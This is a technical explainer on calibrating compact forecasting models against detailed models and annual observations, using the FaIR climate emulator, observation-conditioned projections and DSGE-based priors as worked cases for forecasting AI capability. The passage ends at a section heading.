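# Calibrating compact AI capability forecasting models with detailed models and yearly data

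## What compact and detailed forecasting models are

A forecasting model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about how something works into figures for future years. A large model of AI progress can contain dozens of parameters, the adjustable numbers in its equations, and nobody has good measurements for most of them. A forecaster who tracks how capable the best AI systems are with one figure a year has little data for estimating these parameters, and many combinations of values will match each new figure about equally well.

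One solution is to use two models, a large one and a much smaller one. The forecaster sets the small model's starting values so that it behaves like the large one, then corrects it each year with observed data. Climate scientists do this routinely, and macroeconomists have a formal method for it. AI forecasters have most of the components but have rarely combined them.

### Compact and detailed models

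A compact model relates a few aggregate quantities directly and has few parameters. In climate science, for example, a compact model calculates global temperature from emissions. Compact models are also called reduced-form models, or emulators if they imitate a larger model.

A detailed model represents the processes behind the aggregates. An Earth system model, for instance, simulates the atmosphere and ocean in three dimensions, using time steps of less than an hour. In AI forecasting, the AI Futures Model simulates AI systems gradually taking over AI research. Compact models can still have dozens of parameters. Climate scientists consider the FaIR climate model simple, yet its users vary 45 parameters.

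The obvious advantage of a compact model is speed. An Earth system model can have millions of lines of code, while an emulator, which is a compact climate model, has hundreds or thousands, according to CONSTRAIN's *the role emulator models play in climate change projections*. Smith, Cummins and colleagues (2024) report in *fair-calibrate v1.4.1* that emulators simulate tens to thousands of years per second, while the speed of Earth system models is usually measured in simulated years per day. The larger models were too slow to run the more than 1,800 emission scenarios that the IPCC, the UN body that reviews climate science, had to assess for its sixth assessment.

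Speed also makes checking easier. *Traditional and novel approaches to palaeoclimate modelling* (2012) points out that once an emulator has been properly tested, researchers can run an almost unlimited number of sensitivity experiments, in which they change an input and see how much the output changes. The paper also recommends keeping the emulator as simple as possible so that a person can still interpret its parameters. A forecaster can compare an assumed growth rate of 40% a year with the historical record much more easily than they can check a coefficient that affects the output only through six other equations.

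The main thing a compact model lacks is mechanism, which matters when the future stops resembling the past. A simple curve fitted to ten years of AI progress contains no information about what happens once AI systems do most AI research, because that did not happen in those ten years. A detailed model has to include an explicit assumption about it, which people can inspect and argue over.

A compact model's mechanism matters even when its totals look right, because an error in the mechanism can stay hidden until conditions change. Nayak (2025) compared an emulator with global climate models and found that in some cases the emulator got the average warming right while misrepresenting the underlying physics. The detailed model may also be wrong. The gap that remains between reality and a model run with its best parameter values is called discrepancy.

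### Priors, observations and ensembles

Joining the two models takes some bookkeeping, and Bayesian statistics supplies it. The prior is the probability distribution over a parameter before the forecaster uses a given set of observations. Here it comes from the detailed model. The likelihood is the probability of the observations under each possible value of the parameter. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution after the observations. With θ for the parameter and y for the data, Bayes' rule reads

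$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y)}$$

where p(y) only serves to make the probabilities add up to one.

Hsu, Jeng and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Learning*, give the example of a coin that lands heads on both of its first two flips. Counting alone puts the chance of heads at 100%, which is implausible for an ordinary coin. A mild prior, worth four imaginary earlier flips of which two were heads, lowers the estimate to 4 out of 6, or 67%. If the coin instead lands heads 63 times in 100, the same prior gives 65 out of 104, or 62.5%, so it hardly changes the estimate. Someone with one AI data point a year is much closer to the two-flip case.

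For a quantity with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution the update is a single line of arithmetic. Let the prior have mean m₀ and variance s₀², variance being the square of the standard deviation, and let the observation y have error variance s². Then the posterior mean m₁ and variance s₁² are

$$m_1 = \frac{m_0/s_0^2 + y/s^2}{1/s_0^2 + 1/s^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{s_1^2} = \frac{1}{s_0^2} + \frac{1}{s^2}$$

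In words, the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the observation, each weighted by one over its variance.

Suppose runs of a detailed model give a prior for the growth of a hypothetical capability score, with a mean of 10 points a year and a standard deviation of 2. The first year's measured growth is 20 points, with a measurement error whose standard deviation is 4. The variances are 4 and 16, and each estimate is weighted by the inverse of its variance, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.0625 and the prior counts four times as much as the measurement. The posterior mean is (0.25 × 10 + 0.0625 × 20) / 0.3125 = 12 points a year, and the standard deviation falls from 2 to about 1.8.

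Growth was double the forecast, but the estimate moved by only 2 points. Whether such a small update is reasonable depends on whether the prior's standard deviation should have been as small as 2. If it had been 8, the prior and the data would have swapped weights, and the posterior mean would be 18. With the narrow prior, growth has to be 20 for four years in a row before the data count as much as the prior and the estimate reaches 15. This assumes that errors are independent from year to year. If the measurement is off in the same direction every year, the formula gives too small a variance.

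The observed value y does not appear in the formula for the variance, so the spread would have shrunk to 1.8 even if the measurement had been exactly 10. But a reading of 20 is about 2.2 standard deviations from the value this prior predicts, once measurement error is included, and a miss that large in either direction should happen only about one time in forty. A forecaster who sees such a miss should recheck the prior before trusting the narrower range.

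Real models rarely allow such a neat formula because they have several interacting parameters. Forecasters then use an ensemble, which consists of either many runs of one model with different parameter values or runs of different models on the same question. The IPCC's glossary, *Annex VII* (2021), calls the first a perturbed parameter ensemble and the second a multi-model ensemble. A multi-model ensemble also captures differences between models, but only a comparison with observations can expose errors that all the models share, since these do not show up in the spread. Detailed models are also always few in number. Smith and colleagues warn that there are so few Earth system models that they probably cover too little of the real uncertainty.

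### Fit, sample, constrain

Smith and colleagues divide their work on FaIR into three steps. Other attempts to calibrate a compact model with detailed models and data use some or all of the same steps.

The forecaster first fits the compact model to the detailed models. This means running each detailed model and searching for the compact parameter values that best reproduce its output, which gives one parameter set per detailed model. If only one detailed model exists, the forecaster can run it under many settings and fit the compact model to each run.

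Ten parameter sets are too few to work with, so the forecaster next uses them to estimate a rough probability distribution and draws thousands of new sets from it. These new sets form the prior ensemble. The draws have to preserve correlations between parameters. If the detailed models with fast early growth also slow down soonest, picking each value independently would produce many combinations that no detailed model supports.

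In the last step, the forecaster runs every parameter set over the years already on record and compares the output with what happened. The forecaster can then reject any set that misses the record by more than a chosen tolerance, or keep all the sets and reweight each in proportion to its likelihood. Smith and colleagues reject first, then reweight the sets that remain.

A toy version shows how reweighting works and where it fails. It uses three equally weighted parameter sets from the invented example, with growth of 8, 10 and 12 points a year, and the same measurement of 20 with an error of 4. Applying the likelihoods changes the weights to roughly 6%, 23% and 71%, which raises the average from 10 to 11.3. This is below the exact answer of 12 from the formula above because the ensemble has no members above 12, and reweighting cannot add values that were not sampled. This is one reason to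 sample widely at the second step.

*Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024) describes the fit in the first step as often ill-posed, because quite different parameter values can produce virtually identical output. Many of these values make no physical sense. In the paper's carbon-cycle model, only the ratios between the equilibrium masses of carbon matter, so multiplying every mass by the same number leaves the model's response unchanged. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the available data can determine its value. The masses are not identifiable from the output alone, so the paper imposes extra physical constraints.

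A good fit also proves little on its own. Jackson, Maycock and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in Simple Climate Model Emulations*, found that an emulator can follow a given period closely and still be unreliable for other periods and scenarios. They call for rigorous tests on data not used in the fit. For forecasts, this test is a backtest, which means fitting the model to earlier data only and scoring it on later data.

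### Two senses of calibration

Modellers call this kind of work calibration, which means choosing parameter values, or a distribution over them, so that a model matches observations or a larger model's output. They use the word somewhat loosely. Smith and colleagues, for example, apply it both to their first step and to the finished collection of parameter sets.

Forecasters use "calibrated" in a different sense. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. A compact model can reproduce every past year and still be poorly calibrated in this sense, with 90% ranges that contain the outcome only half the time. Someone with no model at all can be well calibrated by quoting the long-run frequency every time.

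Checking calibration in the forecaster's sense takes many resolved forecasts, and yearly data supply them slowly. A model whose 90% ranges contain the outcome only 70% of the time would still have a 53% chance of missing at most once in five independent yearly forecasts, so five years of decent results would be weak evidence of good calibration. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

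### Quantities in AI forecasts

A compact AI model needs inputs and outputs that someone actually measures or estimates. Five of them come up constantly.

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It excludes the operations needed to run the model afterwards. "Compute" on its own can also refer to chips and data centres.

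**Algorithmic efficiency** is how much capability a given amount of compute yields, relative to a reference year. If developers can match a reference-year result with a quarter of the compute, efficiency has risen to 4.

**Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP at an efficiency of 4 has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵. If capability depends only on this product, a forecaster cannot separate the two factors using capability data alone and needs independent figures for at least one of them.

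**The 50% time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintains the measurements. METR estimates how long human experts need for each task, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success probability against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

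The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. People often misread it as the length of time an AI system can work unattended. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a problem for any compact model that treats every tenfold rise as the same amount of progress. The set of tasks also changes. In November 2026 METR added far longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

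**The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)** is a single score per model that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks (standard tests). Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks, and a model scores higher if it does better on the harder ones. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by assigning values to two reference models. Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, so new results can slightly shift an older model's score, as its *FAQ* explains. A forecaster who updates on the ECI every year therefore has to reload the scores for earlier years too.

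## A climate model fitted to larger models and to yearly temperatures

Climate scientists have carried out all three steps (fit, sample and constrain) on the climate model FaIR (Finite-amplitude Impulse Response), and they repeat the work as new data arrive. FaIR uses yearly emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollutants to calculate their concentrations, then the resulting change in the Earth's energy balance, and finally the global average surface temperature. A separate package, fair-calibrate, finds the parameter values. Smith and colleagues published the version described here, v1.4.1, in December 2024. It combines the output of dozens of Earth system models with observations and IPCC assessments to produce 841 parameter sets, which anyone can use to run FaIR on an emissions scenario.

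### The energy balance equations

FaIR's temperature module reduces the climate to three stacked layers, one at the surface and two deeper in the ocean. Each layer has a single temperature, measured as the change since pre-industrial times:

$$C_1\frac{dT_1}{dt} = F - \kappa_1 T_1 - \kappa_2(T_1 - T_2) + \xi$$

$$C_2\frac{dT_2}{dt} = \kappa_2(T_1 - T_2) - \varepsilon\kappa_3(T_2 - T_3)$$

$$C_3\frac{dT_3}{dt} = \kappa_3(T_2 - T_3)$$

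The T's are the layer temperatures and the C's are heat capacities, the energy it takes to warm a layer by one degree. F is the effective radiative forcing, the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other drivers add to the planet. The surface gains F, loses κ₁T₁ to space because a warmer planet radiates more, and loses heat to the middle layer in proportion to the temperature difference between them. The middle layer passes heat to the bottom layer in the same way. ξ is random noise, and F also contains a random part that fades at a rate γ.

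If the efficacy parameter ε is above 1, the middle layer loses more heat than the bottom layer gains, and the difference represents extra energy radiated to space. This lets the balance between warming and heat loss shift as the deep ocean warms.

Once warming has stopped, all three layers have the same temperature, the exchange terms vanish, and T = F/κ₁. The IPCC estimates that doubling CO₂ produces a forcing of about 3.93 watts per square metre, so a κ₁ of 1.3 gives about 3.0 °C of eventual warming, called the equilibrium climate sensitivity. The heat capacities and the other κ's only affect how long the warming takes. This makes the model difficult to fit to history, because the deep ocean has hardly begun to warm and the historical record provides much more information about the early response than about the eventual warming.

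### Fitting 49 Earth system models

Smith and colleagues fit these equations to 49 models from CMIP6, the sixth round of an international project in which modelling groups run the same experiments. In the experiment they use, each group quadruples CO₂ in a single step and runs its model for 150 years. Smith and colleagues take the yearly surface temperature and the energy imbalance at the top of the atmosphere, subtract any drift the model shows without added CO₂, and search for the parameter values that make the two series most probable.

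The result is 11 numbers for each model: the three heat capacities, the three κ's, ε, γ, the sizes of two random terms, and the forcing from quadrupled CO₂. They judge the match excellent in almost all cases.

A sudden quadrupling of CO₂ gives a strong, clean signal, but since 1850 CO₂ has risen gradually, and aerosols (fine airborne particles, many from burning fuel) have masked part of the warming. FaIR needs more modules for these effects, and fewer modelling groups have run the experiments required to fit them. The carbon cycle parameters come from 11 models, the effect of aerosols on clouds from 13, ozone from six and the lifetime of methane from four.

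### Sampling 1.6 million parameter sets

To get from 49 parameter sets to a distribution, Smith and colleagues use a kernel density estimate. This places a small bell-shaped cloud of probability around each fitted set and averages the clouds:

$$\hat p(\theta) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} N(\theta;\ \theta_i,\ h^2 S)$$

Here θᵢ is the list of 11 parameters for model i, S is the covariance matrix of the 49 lists, and h sets the width of the clouds. Drawing a new parameter set means picking one of the 49 models at random and adding noise with covariance h²S to its parameters. Since the noise has the same correlations as the models, parameters that tend to rise together across the models also tend to rise together in the draws.

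The clouds are wide because there are so few models for so many parameters. Smith and colleagues' software sets h by default to n^(−1/(d+4)), which is about 0.77 for 49 models and 11 parameters. This gives the draws a standard deviation about 26% larger than that of the models. The extra spread helps with the worry that the Earth system models cover too narrow a range, but it also produces some absurd combinations. Smith and colleagues discard and redraw any set that has a negative value, a deeper layer that holds less heat than the one above it, or a κ₁ below 0.3, which would imply a climate sensitivity above about 13 °C.

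Some of the other priors come from IPCC assessments instead of model fits. For the effect of aerosols on clouds, the prior is flat between −1.6 and −0.4 watts per square metre and falls to zero at −2.2 and +0.2, a deliberately wide range around the IPCC's estimate of −1.0. The calibration starts with 1.6 million sampled sets of the 45 parameters. The sampling keeps correlations within each module but treats the modules as independent, so a set with high climate sensitivity is no more likely than any other to have strong aerosol cooling.

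### Rejecting and reweighting

Most of the 1.6 million sets produce a twentieth century that did not happen. Smith and colleagues run every set from 1850 to 2022 and compute its root mean squared error against the average of four temperature datasets:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{173}\sum_{t=1850}^{2022}\left(T_t^{\text{model}} - T_t^{\text{obs}}\right)^2}$$

They reject any parameter set with an error above 0.17 °C, which leaves 224,342, or about 14%. Statisticians call a similar method history matching.

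Smith and colleagues call their choice of 0.17 "somewhat arbitrary". They picked a value that roughly reproduces the IPCC's uncertainty about present-day warming, and they argue that a stricter cutoff could make both the past and the future look too certain. This is a reasonable way to set a tolerance, but it means the width of the surviving ensemble is partly an input.

The cut is also less strict than it sounds, because it averages over 173 years. Ignoring random noise, a parameter set would still pass if it was exactly right until 2002 and then wrong by just under 0.5 °C in each of the last 20 years, which matter most to a forecaster.

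The comparison includes the random terms, so a set whose underlying warming is slightly off can pass by luck, just as the real climate may have followed an unlikely path. Including them also favors runs with less variability, because random swings in the model rarely match the real ones. The ten best sets, with errors of about 0.10 °C, show little variability, and Smith and colleagues note that the final ensemble could be biased toward low variability.

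To correct some of the problems that remain after the cut, Smith and colleagues weight each surviving set so that the ensemble matches eight target distributions at once. Three targets are observed quantities: recent warming, the heat stored in the ocean and the concentration of CO₂. The other five are IPCC assessments, three of aerosol forcing, one of the equilibrium climate sensitivity and one of the transient climate response, which is the warming at the moment CO₂ has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Each target is a normal or skewed normal curve through the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the quantity.

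Unequal weights reduce how much an ensemble is worth. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the number of members if all weights w are the same and drops towards one if a single member dominates. The 224,342 survivors have an effective size of only 4,356. From these Smith and colleagues draw the final 841, following a rule of thumb that the effective size should be at least about five times the number drawn. The number 841 is a convenience. It is one more than 840, which has so many divisors that many percentiles fall exactly on one member.

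The effective sample size is therefore about 0.3% of the original 1.6 million draws. A starting ensemble of 10,000 members would have kept the equivalent of 27, well short of the minimum of about 500 they recommend for a final ensemble. If too few survive, they suggest using a larger prior ensemble, sampling it differently, or loosening the constraints.

### Checks on quantities outside the fit

The final ensemble matches the eight targets closely, but this proves little because the reweighting forces the match. The mismatch at the low end of the transient climate response is more informative. It arises because the IPCC's range extends below the value of every CMIP6 model, so the prior contains few parameter sets there.

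Smith and colleagues also compare the ensemble with several quantities they did not fit, including the share of emitted CO₂ that stays in the air and the warming per trillion tonnes of carbon emitted. FaIR gives lower values and narrower ranges than the IPCC for both. Their explanation is that two and a half centuries of emissions and measured concentrations tightly constrain FaIR's carbon cycle, while the IPCC took its airborne share from idealised runs of large models that reproduce present-day CO₂ less closely.

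FaIR also differs from the IPCC on future warming, projecting more if emissions fall quickly and less if they stay high. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap in the low-emissions case mainly to newer emissions data, and also to uncertainty about the carbon cycle and aerosols that the IPCC's ranges left out or understated.

These explanations are plausible, but they were not predictions. All the comparisons are with expert assessments and other models, and none is a backtest. Smith and colleagues describe agreement with past climate as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a projection.

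### What newer emissions data changed

The same paper presents an older calibration, v1.4.0, alongside v1.4.1. Both use temperatures, ocean heat and CO₂ concentrations through 2022. For emissions, v1.4.0 uses a record that ends in 2014 and a scenario for later years, while v1.4.1 uses estimates of actual global emissions through 2022.

The difference is clear in SSP1-1.9, a scenario with very rapid emission cuts, where median peak warming is 1.57 °C in v1.4.0 and 1.69 °C in v1.4.1. The increase is mainly because emissions did not fall soon after 2015, as the scenario assumed, rather than because the climate is more sensitive than scientists had thought. The world entered the 2020s with more CO₂ in the air than the scenario allowed for, so the same cuts now start later and from a higher level.

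Smith and colleagues checked this by keeping the v1.4.0 parameters and changing only the emissions, so that all scenarios start from 2022. Low-emission scenarios then warmed more and high-emission scenarios warmed less, as they did in the full update, so most of the change came from the inputs. An annual revision therefore has to track both new evidence about how the system responds and new data on its inputs.

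However, the fitted parameters depend partly on the input data. With the v1.4.1 emissions, for example, no methane lifetime within the range of the four large models reproduced measured concentrations, so Smith and colleagues doubled the search range. The best fit was a pre-industrial lifetime of nearly 17 years, much longer than large models usually give. With the older emissions, the fitted lifetime was close to the IPCC's value. They suspect that the newer dataset understates methane emissions, in which case the longer lifetime compensates for the missing gas.

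For most minor gases, they instead scaled the reported emissions until the calculated concentrations matched the 2019 measurements. The factor was 1.08 for nitrous oxide and 7.5 for nitrogen trifluoride, an industrial gas. Modelers have to judge whether to correct such a mismatch by adjusting the emissions data or the parameter, because the fit alone cannot determine which is wrong.

### Yearly data and numbered versions

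IPCC assessments arrive years apart, so annual recalibration needs another source. Since 2023, a large group of climate scientists has updated the IPCC's main figures every year in the Indicators of Global Climate Change, using methods close to the IPCC's. Forster, Walsh and colleagues published the fourth edition, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, in June 2026. They use more than 40 datasets to follow the chain from emissions through concentrations and forcing to temperature. They estimate that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27 °C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4.

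A forecaster can use these indicators at several points in a model. FaIR takes emissions as input, and its output can be checked against concentrations, ocean heat and temperature. If only temperature were available, a model with too much greenhouse warming and too much aerosol cooling could match the data for decades because the two errors offset each other.

Forster and colleagues warn that each update also slightly changes estimates of recent emissions. Laboratories have moved to a new calibration scale for CO₂ that gives values about 0.18 parts per million higher in recent years, so Forster and colleagues converted the older part of the series to match. The choice of definition can matter far more. For 2023, their main estimate of global greenhouse gas emissions is 56.3 billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, while national inventories add up to 45.7 billion, mostly because governments count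 more forest growth as a human-caused carbon sink. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a user has to reload the whole series each year and check that it still measures the same thing.

Smith and colleagues plan to recalibrate FaIR at least once a year alongside the Indicators, and they number the results so that users can tell what changed. In a version number such as v1.4.1:

- The first digit changes if the calibration strategy changes.
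- The second changes if a bug fix or a new prior would alter earlier results even with the same data.
- The third identifies the emissions and constraints. A higher third digit does not mean a better calibration.

They archive each release with its code, prior ensemble and intermediate files, and they fix the random seeds so that others can reproduce it exactly.

| Version | Historical emissions | Temperature record | Rejection threshold |
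|---|---|---|---|
| v1.4.0 | 1750–2014, then a scenario to 2022 | 1850–2022 | 0.17 °C |
| v1.4.1 | 1750–2022 | 1850–2022 | 0.17 °C |
| v1.6.0 | 1750–2023 | 1850–2024 | 0.19 °C |

The later v1.6.0 keeps the 1.6 million draws, the eight-variable fit and the 841 final members. Its documentation, *fair calibration data*, shows that the inputs end in different years. The temperature series runs to 2024, the target for recent warming covers 2004 to 2023 and comes from an earlier edition of the Indicators, and the volcanic data stop in 2021. The same page cautions that the newest calibration is not always the best or the right one for a user's purpose. Someone comparing projections with the IPCC's, for instance, may want the older emissions.

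### Conditioning the large models' output directly

A forecaster can also update the detailed models' output directly instead of the compact model's parameters. Ribes, Qasmi and Gillett (2021) do this with 22 CMIP6 models in *Making climate projections conditional on historical observations*. They smooth each model's temperature runs to remove random variation and represent the result as a vector of 251 values, one for each year from 1850 to 2100. The average of the 22 vectors is the prior mean μ, and their covariance matrix Σ_mod describes how the models differ.

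The 170 yearly observations y, from 1850 to 2019, relate to the true vector x through

$$y = Hx + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim N(0, \Sigma_{\text{obs}})$$

where H is a matrix of ones and zeros that picks out the observed years, and Σ_obs covers both measurement error and natural variability. Because everything is normal, the posterior has an exact formula:

$$\mu_{\text{post}} = \mu + K(y - H\mu), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{post}} = \Sigma_{\text{mod}} - K H \Sigma_{\text{mod}}$$

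$$K = \Sigma_{\text{mod}}H^{T}\left(H\Sigma_{\text{mod}}H^{T} + \Sigma_{\text{obs}}\right)^{-1}$$

The gain matrix K turns each surprise in the observed years into a correction for every year, including future ones. With one parameter and one observation, it reduces to the formula in the previous section. The prior variance of 4 and error variance of 16 used there give K = 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so a surprise of 10 points moves the estimate by 2 points.

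A two-variable example shows how observed warming changes a projection of future warming. Suppose a set of detailed models gives 1.3 °C of warming to date with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 3.2 °C by 2100 with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. Observed warming to date is 1.1 °C with an error of 0.1. The gain for 2100 is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the total variance of the observation, or (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7)/(0.09 + 0.01) = 1.68. An observation 0.2 °C below expectation therefore lowers the 2100 estimate by about 0.34, to 2.86 °C, and the standard deviation shrinks from 0.7 to 0.46. With a correlation of zero, the 2100 estimate would not change, because this method uses past observations to adjust projections only through the correlations in the detailed models.

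Ribes and colleagues find that using the observations changes projected warming in 2100 from 3.2 ± 1.2 °C to 3.0 ± 0.7 °C under SSP2-4.5, a medium-emissions scenario. The ranges shrink by a factor of about three before 2040 and about two by the end of the century.

They also test whether the narrower ranges are reliable. They take out one model run, treat its values up to 2019 as observations, and predict its warming for 2081–2100 from the other models. Over 66 runs, the 90% ranges contain the run's actual warming 86% of the time. One model, CanESM5, supplies 25 of those runs and warms unusually fast. If each model counts equally, the figure is 91%. This is a good check of calibration in the forecaster's sense, though it assumes that the real climate behaves like one more model in the collection.

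A second comparison shows that the prior still affects projections for 2100. Ribes and colleagues repeated the analysis with CMIP5, the previous generation of models. The two sets of constrained projections agree closely about the past and until about 2040, but by 2100 the newer models give 10 to 15% more warming. Differences between the two generations' scenarios explain only part of this gap.

Unlike fair-calibrate, this method needs no rejection threshold or million-member ensemble, and adding a year of data means adding one entry to y. It can also produce values outside the range of the original models, which reweighting cannot do. But 22 models can differ from their average in at most 21 independent ways, so the corrected path is always the average plus some combination of those differences. The method also yields projections only for scenarios that the large models have already run,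 whereas FaIR can take any new emissions pathway.

### Errors in two-layer emulators

FaIR's flexibility is only useful if the energy balance equations hold in conditions they were not fitted to. In the preprint *Errors in simple climate model emulations of past and future global temperature*, Jackson and colleagues tested a two-layer version, the kind the IPCC used in its sixth assessment, against eight large models. They found that the emulator's errors could exceed 0.5 °C in a given year. The whole rise in temperature since the late nineteenth century is less than 1.5 °C.

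Fitting to more history did not reliably help. Fitting two key parameters to 1850–2014 gave a close match up to 2014 but a worse one afterwards. Extending the fit to 2040 improved the match up to 2040 but not always beyond it. For two of the large models, the emulator overestimated both greenhouse warming and aerosol cooling, so the errors partly cancelled in the historical total. They would cancel less in a future where aerosols decline and CO₂ does not. Adding a third layer, which FaIR now has, improved the match when CO₂ was suddenly quadrupled, but for three of the eight models the two-layer version was closer over the historical period.

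Tsutsui and Smith (2024), in *Revisiting two-layer energy balance models for climate assessment*, offer a partial reply. (Chris Smith leads fair-calibrate and co-authored the critical paper.) They built four ensembles that differed in fitting method, in whether they included the efficacy parameter, and in how they treated correlations. The ensembles differed noticeably at first, but all four gave similar projections once they were constrained with observed warming and ocean heat. Tsutsui and Smith conclude that constraining is the most critical step and that it largely removes the earlier differences.

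This suggests that the projections don't depend much on the exact fitting procedure. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because the four ensembles use nearly the same equations and the same observations, so an error in either would affect all four.

*Evaluating Physical Climate Model Emulators for Global Warming Projections* (Nayak, Armour and Battisti, 2025) tests that directly. They treat each of four large models as the real world, keep only the two-layer parameter sets that match that model's warming and ocean heat for 2000–2020, and compare the resulting projections for 2080–2100 with its own. The average projection is close for three models and about 0.4 °C too low for the fourth. So constraining works fairly well on average, as Tsutsui and Smith would expect.

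The spread is less encouraging. Only 36% of the constrained sets fall within the range of the large model MIROC6, and only 12% within the range of HadGEM3. Nayak and colleagues gave the emulator the exact forcing from each model, so faulty data cannot be the cause. The historical record determines only a combination of the feedback and efficacy parameters, so neither is separately identifiable. Many pairs of values fit the past equally well but then give different projections.

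They also suggest that the emulator may systematically underestimate future warming. The pattern of ocean warming in recent decades seems to have made the planet shed heat unusually well. This may not last, but a compact model with a nearly constant feedback will carry the effect forward indefinitely. For each of four large models, they fitted the emulator to the run in which the effect was strongest, and each time it underestimated late-century warming.

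One possible fix is to model the error. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) treats an energy balance model's errors as a discrepancy in the forcing, learns how that discrepancy changes over time and projects it forward. Fair-calibrate instead includes the IPCC's climate sensitivity among its targets, which adds evidence from outside the historical record.

### Using the same observations twice

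A drawback of that remedy is that fair-calibrate uses the temperature record three times. It uses the record directly in the 0.17 °C cut and in the target for recent warming, and indirectly in the targets for climate sensitivity and transient response, because historical warming is one of several lines of evidence in the IPCC's assessment of climate sensitivity.

A forecaster using Bayes' rule should count each observation only once. In the earlier growth example, a measurement of 20 points a year moved the estimate from 10 to 12 ± 1.8. If the forecaster applies the same measurement again by mistake, the estimate becomes 13.3 ± 1.6, which looks more certain even though there is no new information. Further repetitions would move the estimate toward 20 and its standard deviation toward zero.

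Fair-calibrate limits the damage from double counting because it reweights to match target distributions rather than simply multiplying in another likelihood. The final spread in recent warming should be about as wide as the target, however many times the record is used. But the range for quantities without a target, such as warming in 2100, may still be too narrow if the procedure treats overlapping evidence as separate. Smith and colleagues advise care when adding constraints that are correlated with existing ones. They also point out that some of the IPCC's ranges are inconsistent with each other, so no ensemble could match all of them.

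Ribes and colleagues reuse data in a less obvious way. They estimate natural variability from the gap between the observations and the model average, then use that estimate to decide how much weight to give the same observations. They do not account for the uncertainty this adds. The effect is probably small with 170 years of data, but it could be serious in AI forecasting, where there are only five or ten annual data points.

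Annual updating can also lead to double counting. A forecaster can start from the original prior and use the whole record, or start from last year's posterior and use only the new year's data. Combining last year's posterior with the whole record counts every earlier year again. The fair-calibrate releases avoid this by starting over with 1.6 million new draws each time. This also suits data whose past values keep being revised, because the influence of the old values is hard to remove from last year's posterior.

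## How much weight to give a detailed model that may be wrong

A forecaster sets the width of a prior by how much they trust the detailed model behind it. In the earlier growth example, a wider prior raised the estimate from 12 to 18 points a year, and nothing in the calculation showed which width was right.

Macroeconomists have a method for estimating from data how much weight to give a detailed model. *Priors from General Equilibrium Models for VARs* (Del Negro and Schorfheide, 2003; final version 2004) uses a model built from economic theory as the prior for a purely statistical one, and a single number, λ, sets how much weight the theory gets.

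### A statistical model and a structural one

The statistical model is a vector autoregression, or VAR, which predicts several quantities at once from their own recent values. Del Negro and Schorfheide use three quantities: US output growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, which is the interest rate the US central bank steers. Their VAR uses the four previous quarters:

$$y_t = \Phi_0 + \Phi_1 y_{t-1} + \Phi_2 y_{t-2} + \Phi_3 y_{t-3} + \Phi_4 y_{t-4} + u_t$$

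Here y_t holds the three values for quarter t, the Φ's hold the coefficients, and u_t is the forecast error. Each of the three equations has a constant and 12 lagged values, so the VAR has 39 coefficients. Del Negro and Schorfheide estimate them from 80 quarters at a time, which gives about six observations per coefficient in each equation. With so little data, ordinary least squares partly fits the noise in those quarters, which makes the forecasts worse. A VAR also contains no economic theory, so it can't predict what would happen if the central bank changed its policy.

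The structural model is a small dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. It derives the same three quantities from decisions. Households choose how much to consume and work, firms set prices and pay a cost for changing them, and the central bank follows an interest rate rule. A linear approximation reduces all this to three equations:

$$x_t = E_t[x_{t+1}] - \frac{1}{\tau}\left(R_t - E_t[\pi_{t+1}]\right) + (1-\rho_g)g_t + \frac{\rho_z}{\tau} z_t$$

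$$\pi_t = b\,E_t[\pi_{t+1}] + \kappa(x_t - g_t)$$

$$R_t = \rho_R R_{t-1} + (1-\rho_R)(\psi_1\pi_t + \psi_2 x_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

Output x, inflation π and the interest rate R are deviations from their long-run paths, and E_t means the value people expect as of quarter t. In the first equation, spending falls when interest rates are high relative to expected inflation. In the second, firms raise prices faster when output is high or when they expect inflation, and b discounts the future slightly. The third is the central bank's rule, where ψ₁ is how strongly the bank reacts to inflation. The random shocks come from government spending g, technology z and the policy surprise ε.

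The DSGE model has 13 parameters, which together imply values for all 39 VAR coefficients. It is the detailed model here because it represents the processes behind the totals, even though it has fewer free parameters than the VAR. Having fewer parameters makes it useful as a prior, because it excludes most of the coefficient combinations that a short data record cannot rule out.

### Artificial observations

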